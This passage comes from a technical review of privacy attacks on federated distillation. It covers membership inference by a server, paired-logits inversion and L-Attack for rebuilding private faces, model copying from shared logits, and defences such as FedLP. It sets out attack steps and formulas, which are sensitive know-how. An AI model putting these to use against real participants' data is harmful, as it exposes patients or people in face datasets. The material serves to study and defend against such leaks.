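3. It keeps the participants whose estimated mix has a divergence of less than 0.1 from the target's.
4. It uses their scores for the record as the reference curve and compares the target's score with it.

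The server doesn't have to train anything, but the method fails if few participants have a similar label mix. It also becomes less reliable if one of the reference participants trained on the same record, which could happen when two hospitals have treated the same patient.

**Students as references.** In the distillation-based version, the server again obtains the target's prediction for the suspected record. It then trains 32 student models to reproduce the target's predictions on the other shared examples, using a random 80% of them for each student. The students learn the target's general behaviour without training on the record. The target is often noticeably more confident than its students about a record it trained on, while the difference is usually small for other records. Students can inherit some traces of the target's training data, which makes them imperfect references, but the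 remaining difference is enough for the attack to work.

### How many members the attacks found

Shi and colleagues tested the attacks on the participants' private training records and an equal number of records that nobody had trained on. The table gives the percentage of the training records that the distillation-based attack identified in the first round at a 1% false positive rate.

| Private data | Alpha | FedMD | DS-FL | Cronus |
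|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 20.94 | 35.76 | 32.69 |
| | 1 | 17.62 | 29.28 | 23.83 |
| | 0.1 | 9.74 | 12.89 | 7.20 |
| CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the shared set | 10 | 11.20 | 34.61 | 28.28 |
| | 1 | 9.47 | 25.94 | 19.32 |
| | 0.1 | 7.79 | 11.34 | 5.61 |
| CINIC-10 | 10 | 13.83 | 17.32 | 15.91 |
| | 1 | 10.96 | 13.94 | 12.07 |
| | 0.1 | 5.91 | 6.81 | 6.46 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 3.07 | 1.85 | 1.73 |
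| | 1 | 3.30 | 1.71 | 1.62 |
| | 0.1 | 1.88 | 1.39 | 1.21 |
| Purchase | 10 | 1.94 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| | 1 | 1.98 | 5.64 | 2.69 |
| | 0.1 | 1.41 | 5.04 | 3.04 |

The best result was 35.76%, for DS-FL on CIFAR-10. Even at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack found 19.42% of the members, which is a serious leak for those participants.

The version that uses other participants needs them to have similar label mixes, so Shi and colleagues tested it only at alpha = 10. It found 20% to 22% of members on CIFAR-10, about 11% on CINIC-10, 4% to 6% on shopping records and at most 3.24% on clothing images. A server can therefore do fairly well without training any reference models.

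On clothing images, each attack found fewer than 4% of members. One likely reason is that models can learn this task without memorising many images. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds that the likelihood ratio attack works better the more a model's loss on new data exceeds its loss on training data. Models trained alone were much more accurate on new clothing images than on new CIFAR-10 images. This can't fully explain the results, because models trained alone were even less accurate on CINIC-10, yet the attack found fewer members there than on CIFAR-10. The CINIC-10 participants used a different network and had 7,200 images each instead of 4,000.

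The results on clothing images offer hospitals little reassurance, because a hospital training a large network on a few dozen annotated scans would probably overfit more than any participant in these tests. The tests did not include such a case.

### What raises or lowers the leakage

Stronger label skew protected members. In DS-FL on CIFAR-10, the share of members found fell from 35.76% at alpha = 10 to 12.89% at alpha = 0.1, where the skew is stronger. A model trained mostly on cats is confident about nearly every cat, including those it has never seen, so members are harder to distinguish from non-members. However, accuracy is also poor under strong skew, and the label mix is more useful to an attacker.

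The size of the shared set and the amount of private training also matter. The table shows both attacks on DS-FL with CIFAR-10 at alpha = 1. The membership attack is the distillation-based one in the first three rows and presumably in the rest.

| Setting | Label-mix divergence | Members found at 1% false positives (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 shared examples | 0.10 | 29.28 |
| 7,500 shared examples | 0.09 | 31.84 |
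| 10,000 shared examples | 0.07 | 32.01 |
| 2 passes over the private data | 0.15 | 8.10 |
| 4 passes over the private data | 0.10 | 14.64 |
| 6 passes over the private data | 0.09 | 15.43 |

Doubling the shared set made little difference to membership inference, as 5,000 examples were already enough for a strong attack. The number of training passes over the private data mattered more. Going from two passes to four nearly doubled the share of members found, while going from four to six added less than a percentage point. Participants could limit the leakage by training for fewer passes, but the consensus also gains new knowledge through these passes. Adding noise during training lowers the leakage further but considerably reduces accuracy.

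Using unrelated shared images made the attack's most confident identifications much rarer but did not stop the attack. When DS-FL used CIFAR-100 images at alpha = 10, the attack still found 34.61% of members, almost as many as with CIFAR-10 images. At a 0.1% false positive rate, the share found fell from 19.42% with CIFAR-10 images to 10.92% with CIFAR-100 images. At alpha = 1, it fell from 11.29% to 2.40%.

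Differences between the designs are harder to interpret. Shi and colleagues attribute the lower figures for Cronus to its use of probabilities instead of logits, which they say makes the students worse imitations. But participants in the original DS-FL design also send probabilities, so this explanation works only if the tested version sent logits. Taking the logarithms of unrounded probabilities also recovers the logits up to a constant, which softmax ignores. Sending probabilities is therefore not much of a defence unless participants round them.

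FedMD's lower figures on CIFAR-10 have a clearer cause. Its participants first train on the labeled shared set, which in these tests included the suspected records the server had added. Every participant had therefore trained on those records, whether or not they were in its private data. An unlabeled shared set would remove this accidental protection.

The distillation-based attack weakened in later rounds and then levelled off, as exchanging predictions made the models overfit less. The percentages above come from the first round, so they are closer to the worst case than to an average over training. However, a server needs the attack to work well in only one round.

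### Adding the suspected record to the shared set

The high figures for both membership attacks depend on the server adding the suspected record to the shared set. Only a server that already has the scan and knows its correct label can do this. It must then send the scan to the target hospital, and in the published procedure it sends it to all the others as well. If the scan belongs to a real patient, this discloses it to every participant. The target can also notice the attack by comparing the shared scans with its own.

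Whether such a server is "honest but curious" depends on who compiles the shared set. A server that is allowed to choose among the shared examples can make the balanced selection used to estimate a label mix without breaking the rules. For membership inference, however, Shi and colleagues have the server add a record from outside the shared set. This is allowed if the protocol lets the server assemble the set, but it violates the agreement if the participants have agreed on a set.

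Valadi and colleagues use a stricter definition, which also rules out any change to the model, the loss or the training procedure. A server that plants a record doesn't change the model or the loss, but it does change what participants train on, because they also learn the consensus label for that record. Takahashi and colleagues call their attacking server "malicious", and Shi and colleagues use the same word in one passage. "Active" would better describe a server that plants records.

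### Withholding answers and fixing the set

A cautious hospital could refuse to send predictions for shared scans that are also in its training data. Shi and colleagues tested two ways around this on CIFAR-10 at alpha = 10, using other participants as references. One is to train a student model on the predictions the hospital does send, then run it on the missing record. This identified 4.53% of members at a 1% false positive rate. The other is to send the hospital copies of the record with slight random noise added to the image, and use its predictions for those. This identified 4.23%, and more elaborate versions of the method might do better.

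Without any refusals, the same attack had found 20% to 22% in the first round, so withholding removed most of the leakage. The test leaves out the simpler problem that refusals themselves reveal information. If a hospital refuses only when a scan is in its training data, every refusal confirms membership. To make refusals ambiguous, it would also have to refuse on enough other scans, chosen in a way the server can't predict.

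Fixing the shared set before training avoids this. The participants agree on the examples, check that none of their private records are among them, and reject later additions. They can then predict on the whole set in every round, as in the design that *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning* (2024) studies. If that uses too much bandwidth, they can predict on a random subset each round, provided the server doesn't control the selection. Fixing the set isn't enough if the server compiled it alone, because the server could have included the suspected records from the start.

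With a properly fixed set, the server can no longer request predictions for a chosen patient's scan or for altered copies of it. It can still train a student model on the ordinary predictions and query that model instead. The 4.53% is the closest available measurement of what this would reveal, but it is inexact because the other participants in that test still gave their own predictions for the suspected record. With a fixed set, the server would have to imitate their models too.

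Fixing the set of shared examples does almost nothing to hide the label mix. A server that knows the examples' labels, or can guess most of them, can collect predictions on the whole set and then average over a balanced subset. It can also still try to reconstruct a participant's model from the logits it receives, which *Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning* (2026) shows is possible.

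## Rebuilding private images from predictions

Unlike a membership attack, which needs a record the attacker already has, model inversion tries to recover a picture of what a class looks like in the private training data. Fredrikson and colleagues showed in 2015 that this can work without access to a model's weights. They recovered recognisable faces from the confidence values a model returned when queried, as *Robust Privacy* (2026) recounts.

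Such an attacker submits images of its own choice and watches how the predictions change. A server can't do this when the participants have fixed the shared set. In 2023 Takahashi and colleagues described paired-logits inversion, an attack that works without such queries.

### The steps of paired-logits inversion

The participants train face recognition models, so each class is one person. Their private data consists of clear photographs. The shared set contains clear photographs of other people, and also less revealing pictures of the people in the private data, for example with masks over their mouths. To rebuild the clear face of one of them, the server proceeds as follows:

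1. It trains a face recognition model of its own on the shared set.
2. For every clear photograph in the shared set, it pairs its own model's prediction with the participant's. It then trains a second network, the inversion network, to turn each pair back into the photograph.
3. It calculates which pair of predictions a clear photograph of the target person should produce.
4. It feeds this pair to the inversion network, which outputs a face.
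5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for every participant and keeps the best result.

Step 3 relies on a "confidence gap". The participant's model has trained on clear photographs of the target, so it should recognise another one easily. The server's model knows the target only with a mask and should be less sure. If both models were confident, the picture would more likely be a masked one. The server therefore looks for the pair of predictions that maximises

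$$Q = p^k_j + p^0_j + \alpha H(p^0)$$

where $p^k_j$ and $p^0_j$ are the probabilities that the participant's and the server's models give to person $j$. $H(p^0)$ is the entropy of the server's prediction, and $\alpha$ sets how much it counts. The maximum has an exact solution. The participant's model gives person $j$ a probability of 1, and with $J$ people in total, the server's model gives

$$p^0_j = \frac{e^{1/\alpha}}{J-1+e^{1/\alpha}}$$

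and shares the rest equally among the others. Takahashi and colleagues used $\alpha = 5$. With 1,000 people, the server's model then gives the target 0.122% and everyone else 0.100%, so it has almost no idea who is in the picture.

The inversion network can probably rebuild the target's face without training on a picture of the target because the predictions for other people's photographs also contain information about the target. If the participant's model gives some public face an unusually high probability of being person 12, that face probably shares features with person 12, and the inversion network can learn which features go with that probability. The server makes these small probabilities larger by applying softmax with a temperature of 3. At high temperatures, the rebuilt faces looked like composites of several people.

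To keep the faces realistic, the server also pulls them towards the prior image, a rough estimate of the target's face. When the shared set has labels, they identify which masked pictures show the target, so the server can average the unmasked versions of those pictures. Without labels, it uses the average of all clear public faces as the prior for everyone. A weight $\gamma$ sets the strength of the pull.

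Step 5 is necessary because the server doesn't know which participant has the target's photographs. The server chooses the face least like those rebuilt from the other participants' predictions, with a penalty for noisy images. A good choice also reveals which participant holds that person's data.

### Results on three collections of faces

Takahashi and colleagues tried to rebuild the faces of 200 people in each of three collections. The less revealing pictures were masked faces in LFW, photographs from the person's youth in LAG, and blurred photographs in FaceScrub. They attacked FedMD, DS-FL and FedGEMS. FedGEMS is a related design in which the server trains its own model and sends out that model's predictions. The table gives success rates in percent. The "older attack" is a 2019 inversion method that doesn't compare the participant's model with a server model.

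| Photographs | Scheme | Older attack, 1 participant | Paired logits, 1 participant | Older attack, 10 participants | Paired logits, 10 participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | FedMD | 92.5 | 94.0 | 7.0 | 74.5 |
| | DS-FL | 87.0 | 91.5 | 2.0 | 62.5 |
| | FedGEMS | 1.0 | 29.0 | 0.5 | 20.0 |
| LAG | FedMD | 16.5 | 60.0 | 0.0 | 63.5 |
| | DS-FL | 70.0 | 71.0 | 6.5 | 15.0 |
| | FedGEMS | 0.5 | 17.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 |
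| LFW | FedMD | 2.0 | 99.5 | 10.0 | 79.0 |
| | DS-FL | 73.5 | 99.5 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| | FedGEMS | 2.5 | 91.0 | 9.5 | 71.5 |

The paper reports that the new attack performed best in every setting, but its figures show one exception, DS-FL on LFW with ten participants. Using the server's predictions clearly helped. Without them, and without a prior image, the attack's success against FedMD with ten participants was 5 to 14.5 points lower.

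With ten participants, DS-FL leaked much less than FedMD on LAG and LFW, partly because the attack's settings suited FedMD better. With other settings, the attack's success rate against DS-FL rose from 15.0% to 32.5% on LAG and from 15.5% to 45.5% on LFW. A real attacker would have trouble finding the best settings, because it couldn't check its results against the private photographs.

### What counts as a success

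As in the earlier comparison with gradient inversion, the rebuilt face had to be closer to the target's average private photograph than to any other average picture. The measure was SSIM, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. This test is strict in that a method that knew nothing about the target would pass it at most once in 200 tries.

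But the test sets no minimum similarity, and nobody has to be able to recognise the face. The results for FedMD on LFW with ten participants show how far apart success and similarity can be:

| Temperature | Success (%) | Average similarity to the private image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.5 | 0.745 |
| 1 | 24.5 | 0.740 |
| 3 | 79.0 | 0.476 |
| 5 | 71.0 | 0.367 |

At the two lower temperatures, the rebuilt faces were more similar to the right person, but most failed the test. These faces were smooth and generic, so they resembled everyone fairly well. At higher temperatures, the faces were noisier but kept the features that distinguish one person from another.

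### How much came from the public pictures

The prior image makes the results harder to interpret because the server creates it from public pictures of the target. The next table shows how the attack's success against FedMD changed with the weight of the prior image, again with ten participants. The last row gives the similarity between the prior images and the private ones.

| Weight of the prior image | FaceScrub | LAG | LFW |
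|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 65.5% | 76.5% |
| 0.03 | 74.5% | 63.5% | 79.0% |
| 0.1 | 75.0% | 47.0% | 88.0% |
| 0.3 | 70.5% | 21.5% | 96.5% |
| 1 | 65.5% | 2.0% | 100.0% |
| Similarity of the prior image | 0.860 | 0.483 | 0.923 |

The 100% on LFW is weak evidence of how much the predictions leak. Digitally removing the masks already gave images with a similarity of 0.923, higher than that of the rebuilt faces at any setting, so a server with the masked photographs hardly needed the participants' predictions. Takahashi and colleagues don't report how often these prior images would have passed the test on their own.

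The results on LAG are the best evidence that the predictions themselves leak. The prior images for this dataset, made by digitally ageing photographs from each person's youth, were poor guesses, and relying on them reduced the attack's success to 2%. Without a prior image, the attack succeeded for 65.5% of the people. The information used to rebuild those images must have come from the models' predictions, although the models had also trained on labeled photographs of the same people when young.

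Several other conditions favoured the attacker. The images were only 64 by 64 pixels. Every model had one convolutional layer and one fully connected layer, and the scores of such a shallow network probably depend on the pixels in a simpler way than a modern network's scores do. The shared set also closely resembled the private data, and *Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning* notes that the attack depends on this resemblance.

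The size of the shared set mattered less. In one test, 500 people were private instead of 200, which left fewer for the shared set. The attack's success rate against FedMD fell from 63.5% to 47.4% on LAG, but only from 74.5% to 72.6% on FaceScrub, where just 30 people would have remained with clear public photographs. The smaller shared set may not explain the whole drop, because having more private people also means a rebuilt face could be mistaken for more others.

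### A typical face instead of a photograph

The attack produces one representative image per class, not photographs from the training data, which Takahashi and colleagues name as a limitation. How much harm such an image does depends on what the classes are. If hospitals train a model to sort scans into "tumour", "cyst" and "healthy", the attack would at best produce a typical tumour scan, like one in a textbook, that belongs to no patient.

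In face recognition, a typical image of the class is a portrait of one person. *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2023) gives the example of a high-security building that admits staff by their faces. An attacker who inverts the model could find out what the authorised staff look like without having a list of them. The same risk exists wherever a class contains only one person's data, as in models that identify people by voice or handwriting, or when only one patient in the training data has a particular diagnosis.

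An honest-but-curious server can run paired-logits inversion without changing any of the messages it sends, so fixing the shared set in advance doesn't stop the attack. Removing every picture of people who appear in the private data from the shared set would take away the prior images and the server model's knowledge of those people, but the participants would have to know whom to leave out.

### L-Attack

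*Privacy Leakage from Logits Attack and Its Defense in Federated Distillation* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a second attack, called L-Attack. The paper presents it as the first demonstration that logits leak private data, although paired-logits inversion had appeared a year earlier. L-Attack doesn't need pictures of the target class, but the server has to interfere with the training.

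The attack builds on generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates images and a second, the discriminator, scores them. Here the target participant's model serves as the discriminator. The server adds generated images to the shared set, receives the target's predictions for them, and adjusts the generator so that the target's model predicts the chosen class more strongly for its images.

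Normally this adjustment requires a gradient computed through the target's model, which the server doesn't have. It estimates the gradient by also sending slightly altered copies of each generated image:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\,\frac{L(x+\varepsilon u_i)-L(x)}{\varepsilon}\,u_i$$

Here $L$ is the loss that the server calculates from the target's predictions, $d$ is the number of values in the image $x$, and each $u_i$ is a random direction in which the server changes the image by a small amount $\varepsilon$. If a change lowers the loss, the generator shifts its images in that direction. The tests used 5, 10 or 20 directions, so each estimate for one image took between 6 and 21 predictions.

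In the attacking rounds, the server also sends the target its own predictions instead of the average. Xiao, Yang and colleagues call this server semi-honest, but sending a false consensus breaks the protocol. The target could detect this, because the "consensus" would match its own predictions exactly.

In the tests on handwritten digits and clothing, each participant held two classes, and the shared set contained neither of the target's classes. The generator still produced recognisable zeros, ones, sixes and clothes. For faces from the CelebA collection, the server had no real public images and started from dummy ones, and the generated images showed some facial features. Xiao, Yang and colleagues measured similarity by comparing image features extracted by a standard network. Cosine similarity to the private images was 0.92 to 0.96 for generated images and below zero for random noise.

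The evidence for L-Attack is weaker than that for paired-logits inversion. Almost any picture of a digit looks more like a zero than random noise does, so real images of other classes would have been a fairer baseline. The paper reports no success rate, and training continued until the generated images were satisfactory, so readers can't tell how often the attack fails. A typical zero also isn't private information. L-Attack adds a way to rebuild a class that is missing from the shared set, but it needs control over that set, so participants can stop it by refusing new examples. Secure aggregation would block both attacks in their published form, since each uses one participant's separate predictions.

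### Why soft labels could make inversion easier

In prediction sharing, participants train on soft labels in every round. Results on label smoothing suggest that this could itself increase the risk from inversion. Label smoothing is a common training technique that moves a little of the correct label's weight to the other classes. With $C$ classes and a smoothing factor $\alpha$, the label $y$ becomes

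$$y' = (1-\alpha)\,y + \frac{\alpha}{C}$$

For three classes and $\alpha = 0.3$, the label (1, 0, 0) becomes (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). With $\alpha = -0.3$, it becomes (1.2, −0.1, −0.1), which penalizes the model for giving any probability to the wrong classes.

Struppek and colleagues trained face recognition models in all three ways and attacked them with full access to the weights. The table gives the models' accuracy on new photographs and the share of rebuilt faces that a separate classifier assigned to the right person, both in percent.

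| Training labels | FaceScrub accuracy | FaceScrub attack | CelebA accuracy | CelebA attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 94.9 | 94.3 | 87.1 | 81.8 |
| Smoothed, $\alpha=0.1$ | 97.4 | 95.2 | 95.1 | 92.9 |
| Negatively smoothed, $\alpha=-0.05$ | 91.5 | 14.3 | 83.6 | 26.4 |

Label smoothing made the models more accurate and easier to invert, especially when there were few photographs per person. A small two-dimensional example shows why. A model trained on hard labels was confident almost everywhere, so an attack that searched for a confident point stopped 3.23 units from the nearest training example. A model trained on smoothed labels was confident only close to its training data, so the same search ended 0.65 units away.

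Consensus labels may have a similar effect, but these tests don't establish it. Participants apply consensus labels to shared images and usually keep hard labels for their private ones. Unlike smoothing, the consensus also doesn't spread the remaining probability evenly.

Negative smoothing is also a much weaker defence than it first appeared. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) changed the attack's loss function and raised its learning rate tenfold, which increased its success against a negatively smoothed FaceScrub model from 10.5% to 69.2%. The defence had mostly disrupted one attack's search, and the model still contained the information needed to reconstruct faces. Negative smoothing would also suit prediction sharing poorly, because it suppresses the small probabilities that other participants learn from.

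### Later attacks and doubts about the success rates

As of late 2026, no independent group appears to have published a successful or failed replication of paired-logits inversion or L-Attack, or a stronger reconstruction from predictions on a fixed shared set. Research on prediction sharing has moved towards other attacks. Shi and colleagues suggest that a server could use what it learns about label mix and membership to generate imitations of private data, but their own attacks don't include that step.

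Inversion of ordinary models has advanced further. In *From Head to Tail*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rebuild high-resolution images from a model's outputs alone, with about 5% of the queries that earlier attacks needed. Some attacks work even when the model returns only its top class, according to *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026). These attackers can choose their queries, which a fixed shared set prevents.

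Published success rates for such attacks can overstate or understate how many faces were recognisably rebuilt. Most studies count a rebuilt face as a success if a second classifier, trained on the same private data, identifies it as the right person. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, instead had a multimodal language model compare each rebuilt face with four real photographs of that person. For one attack on FaceScrub, the success rate dropped from 91% to 28%, because the classifier had accepted many images that didn't look like the person. Smith and colleagues found the opposite error for one model, where the usual classifier recognised 43% of the rebuilt faces and a classifier trained to rely on more visible features recognised 90% of them.

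The test used for paired-logits inversion compares images directly, so it avoids the problem that Ho and colleagues describe. But neither test shows whether a human would recognise the person, so the figures of 63.5% to 79.0% for FedMD don't measure the share of people someone could identify.

The more recent attacks could still apply to prediction sharing if the server first trains a copy of a participant's model on the predictions it receives. The server could then query the copy as often as it liked and compute gradients through it.

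## Copying a participant's model and what the copy inherits

In distillation, a student model trains on another model's predictions. A hospital sends such predictions in each round, so the server can use them to train a copy of the hospital's model. The copy may do the same job as the original, even though the server never received the weights.

### Stealing a model without choosing the inputs

Model stealing usually happens through a public interface, where the attacker sends inputs it chooses and trains a model on the answers. In *Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning*, Wan, Gao and colleagues assume the attacker is an honest-but-curious server with much less freedom. It can't select the shared examples and doesn't know the participant's network design or what the private data look like. It has only the shared set and the logits the participant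 has sent so far.

Their attack, AdaMSA, has two steps. For each shared example $x$, the server first averages the participant's logits $p^t(x)$ from the latest round $T$ and the $T_0$ rounds before it, giving later rounds slightly more weight:

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{\sum_{t=T-T_0}^{T} t\, p^t(x)}{\sum_{t=T-T_0}^{T} t}$$

It then trains its own network on the shared set to reproduce these averages. The main tests averaged over four rounds ($T_0 = 3$). In round 30 the weights are 0.24, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.26, so the result is almost a plain average. The participant's model makes slightly different mistakes in each round, and averaging cancels some of them. Rounds from too early in training add little because the model was still poor.

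### Copies as accurate as the original

Wan and colleagues tested three settings with ten participants each. In the first, the private data were 300 handwritten characters from EMNIST, and the shared set was unlabeled digits from MNIST. In the other two, the private data were 10,000 photographs of house numbers (SVHN), and the shared images were unrelated everyday photographs, from CIFAR-10 in one setting and TinyImageNet in the other. For comparison, they also ran versions with shared images from the same collection as the private ones. The table gives accuracy in percent on new images of the same kind as the private data.

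| Private data | Shared set | Participant's model | Copy from the last round | Copy from four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | Same collection | 83.43 | 80.10 | 83.79 |
| Characters | MNIST digits | 82.97 | 79.43 | 82.68 |
| House numbers | Same collection | 71.11 | 68.77 | 71.25 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 53.57 | 52.21 | 53.78 |
| House numbers | TinyImageNet | 51.14 | 51.17 | 53.54 |

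The copies made from four rounds of predictions were about as accurate as the originals in every row. Using several rounds instead of only the last added between 1.6 and 3.7 points of accuracy, so a server with only the last round's predictions could still make a copy nearly as accurate as the original.

The most surprising result is that copying works even with unrelated images. A model trained on house numbers returns ten logits even for a photograph of a frog, and those logits depend on the shapes and edges the model responds to. A network that reproduces them for thousands of photographs probably learns to respond to similar shapes. Unrelated images lowered the copy's score from 71.25% to 53.78%, which gives some protection, but they made the participant's own model worse by the same amount.

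The attack also worked when the participant used a different network design. A participant using AlexNet, an older eight-layer network, had 75.10% accuracy, and the copy had 75.33%. With the strongest label skew tested (alpha = 0.5), the accuracies were 63.99% and 64.02%.

Two equally accurate models can still give different answers. If each is right 71% of the time, they could disagree on up to 58% of the images, which would happen if they never made a mistake on the same one. Wan and colleagues measured accuracy but not agreement, so their results show that the server obtained an equally useful model, though it may differ from the original on many images.

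Without attacking anyone, the server could also train a network on the consensus labels, which it computes itself. That network might be as accurate as the copies, particularly when all participants hold similar data, but the paper doesn't compare them. If they were equally accurate, the server could still get a good model from the consensus alone, and secure aggregation would only hide how one participant's model differs from the others.

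### A bound based on the distance between datasets

Wan and colleagues relate the risk to the distance between the shared and the private data. Suppose a fraction $s$ of the shared set comes from the same source as the private data and the rest from an unrelated source. If $\epsilon_{\text{shared}}(h)$ and $\epsilon_{\text{private}}(h)$ are the error rates of a model $h$ on the two datasets, then

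$$\lvert \epsilon_{\text{shared}}(h) - \epsilon_{\text{private}}(h)\rvert \le (1-s)\left(\tfrac12 d + \lambda\right)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the smallest sum of error rates on the two sources that any single model can achieve. Two models of the same type may disagree at different rates on the private source and the unrelated one, and $d$ is twice the largest difference between these rates for any pair of such models.

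With $s = 0.5$, $d = 0.8$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the bound is 0.25, so a copy that is wrong on 20% of the shared set would be wrong on at most 45% of the private data. As $s$ approaches 1, the bound falls to zero, and a copy that does well on the shared set must do equally well on the private data. In the tests, raising $s$ improved both the participants' models and the copies. Wan and colleagues conclude that usefulness and risk rise together, because more informative logits help both the other participants and the copier.

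The bound doesn't explain why the attack works with unrelated images. Two flexible networks could agree on every image of a house number and disagree on almost every image of a frog, so $d$ is probably close to its maximum of 2. The bound is then about 100% or more. An image of a frog also has no correct digit, so an error rate on such images is hard to interpret. The bound holds for any model, copied or not, so it can't show how much the logits reveal.

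### Losing a model and losing a record's privacy

Copying a model mainly harms the model's owner. A company that paid for the data and the annotation might refuse to take part if the server's operator could copy the model trained on them. But the copy doesn't necessarily disclose anything about a patient. It may recognise tumours as well as the original because it has learned what tumours look like.

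The copy can still replace the original in attacks on individual records, as a student model did when Shi and colleagues tested withheld predictions. Such attacks require more than high accuracy. To reveal whether a record was in the training data, for instance, the copy must also have inherited traces of individual private records.

### Disturbing one logit

Wan and colleagues propose a defence against copying, FedLP. Before each upload, a participant does the following:

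1. It draws one random number $Z$ from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. For each class, it calculates how much a copier's next training step would change if it added $Z$ to that class's logit for every shared example. It can't see the copy, so it uses its own model from the previous round instead.
3. It picks the class with the largest effect, adds $Z$ to that logit for every shared example, and sends the result.

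If $G$ is the gradient that the copier would compute, $p(x)$ the original logits and $e_j$ a vector with a 1 for class $j$ and 0 elsewhere, the participant picks the class

$$j^* = \arg\max_j \sum_x \lVert G(p(x) + Z e_j) - G(p(x)) \rVert$$

FedLP limited copying with less loss of accuracy for the participants than adding independent noise to all logits. In the first setting, at the noise levels that held the copy to 70% accuracy, participants lost about 8 points less with FedLP. But the loss was still large. On house numbers, holding the copy to about 61% lowered the participant's accuracy from 71% to 59%, so the copy was still at least as accurate as the model it imitated.

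The design also has a weakness that the tests don't cover. Because $Z$ and the chosen class are the same for all shared examples, the change has the same effect as altering one number in the network's last layer, the bias towards that class. A copier can learn everything else correctly and then use a few labeled examples to search for the right bias. Hinton and colleagues corrected a student model's bias against the digit 3 in much the same way. Averaging over four rounds would disturb at most four of these biases.

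FedLP also gives no formal privacy guarantee. Wan and colleagues prove that, for small noise, it disturbs the estimated gradient at least as much as Gaussian noise of the same expected size spread over all classes. They also prove that the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and changed soft labels is at most $\sigma^2/4$. The second result limits the damage to training, but neither limits what a server can learn. Differential privacy would require noise that masks the effect of any single record on everything the participant sends. With ten classes, FedLP sends nine of the ten logits unchanged, so if one patient's record altered any of those nine, the server would receive the full change.

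### Private records behind predictions on other data

In *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (2023), Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues warned that distillation alone doesn't protect a teacher's training data. They trained teachers on 30,000 CIFAR-10 images and students on the teachers' soft labels for 14,725 other images, after removing near-duplicates. To attack a student, they trained imitation teachers with and without the suspected record, distilled each into an imitation student, and applied the likelihood ratio test to the results.

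On average, the attack was less successful on students than on teachers, but distillation barely protected some records. For 5% of the records, it lowered the attack's accuracy by less than 8 points on CIFAR-10, 5 points on shopping records and 4 points on Texas hospital stays.

Their second attack is closer to prediction sharing. The attacker sees only the teacher's predictions on other examples, never its prediction for the suspected record. Using imitation teachers, the attacker finds the ten examples whose predictions change most when the record is in the training data. For each example, the attacker computes a likelihood ratio from the teacher's logit for the suspected record's class, then multiplies the ten ratios. For a photograph of a red parrot, the attack used predictions on ten other pictures to tell with 73% accuracy whether the photograph had been in the training data. Only two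 of the ten pictures showed birds. Most of the others had similar red colours, and a model trained on the parrot gave them slightly higher logits for the bird class.

Fixing the shared set in advance doesn't stop this attack, because the server doesn't need to add the suspected record to the set. However, the attack takes a lot of computation. It used 4,000 imitation models, and the attacker had to have the record before training them. Over all CIFAR-10 records, it found 0.1% of members at a false positive rate of 0.01%, which is ten times better than guessing. Jagielski and colleagues call the attack generally impractical and use it mainly to explain how the information gets through. They attacked a single set of predictions. A server in prediction sharing receives new ones every round, which could make the attack stronger.

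Near-duplicates of private records in the student's data also increased leakage, so hospitals choosing a shared set should look for near-identical scans as well as identical ones. Two scans taken minutes apart could be similar enough to have this effect. Using an unrelated shared set is not a reliable defence, because unrelated images caused more leakage than related ones. When the student's images came from CIFAR-100, the teacher's predictions were less certain, and these more evenly spread predictions carried more information about its training data. Shi and colleagues had found less leakage with CIFAR-100, but their server also obtained a prediction for the suspected record itself.

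The attack on the finished student also worked better than the attack on the predictions, although the student can't contain more information about the private records than the predictions it trained on. Training apparently combined weak evidence from many predictions into a signal that was easier to detect. A server operator who only wants to learn about the records might therefore still benefit from making a copy.

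### Memorized labels in soft labels

The parrot changed the predictions for pictures that resembled it. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) examined whether soft labels can also carry facts that follow no pattern. They assigned random labels to random inputs and trained a teacher to memorize them. They then trained a student on the teacher's soft labels for some of these inputs and tested it on the rest. Because the labels were random, the student could do better than guessing only if the soft labels carried information about the withheld items.

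In a small example with three classes, students trained on hard labels got about 30% of the withheld items right, and students trained on soft labels about 50%. In a larger test, a GPT-2 language model learned 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each assigned to one of 1,000 classes. The students started from the same pretrained model:

| Share of the sequences given to the student | Correct on the withheld sequences |
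|---|---|
| 20% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 80% | 65.2% |
| Guessing | 0.1% |

In a linear model with two classes, the logit is a weighted sum of the inputs, so each logit gives the student one equation for the teacher's weights. If a teacher with two weights returns 5 for the input (1, 2) and 4 for (2, 1), its weights must be 1 and 2. The student can then calculate the teacher's answer for any other input, including the withheld ones. If the teacher has 1,600 weights, the student needs about 1,600 logits. A linear teacher of that size can memorize up to about 3,200 random labels. If it has memorized 2,000, a student with the logits for 1,600 of them can recover the other 400. In the experiments, students reached 99% accuracy when the number of logits almost exactly matched the number of weights.

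Some students with a hidden layer memorized the soft labels and learned a little about the withheld items. Others, given enough soft labels, suddenly matched the teacher everywhere during training and reached 100% accuracy. The conference abstract of *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (ICLR 2026) links perfect recovery in linear and one-hidden-layer models to this complete match with the teacher. The effect depends heavily on temperature, which was set high, at 20, in the GPT-2 test. At very low temperatures, soft labels turn into hard labels and the effect disappears. Setting the smallest probabilities to zero also weakened it.

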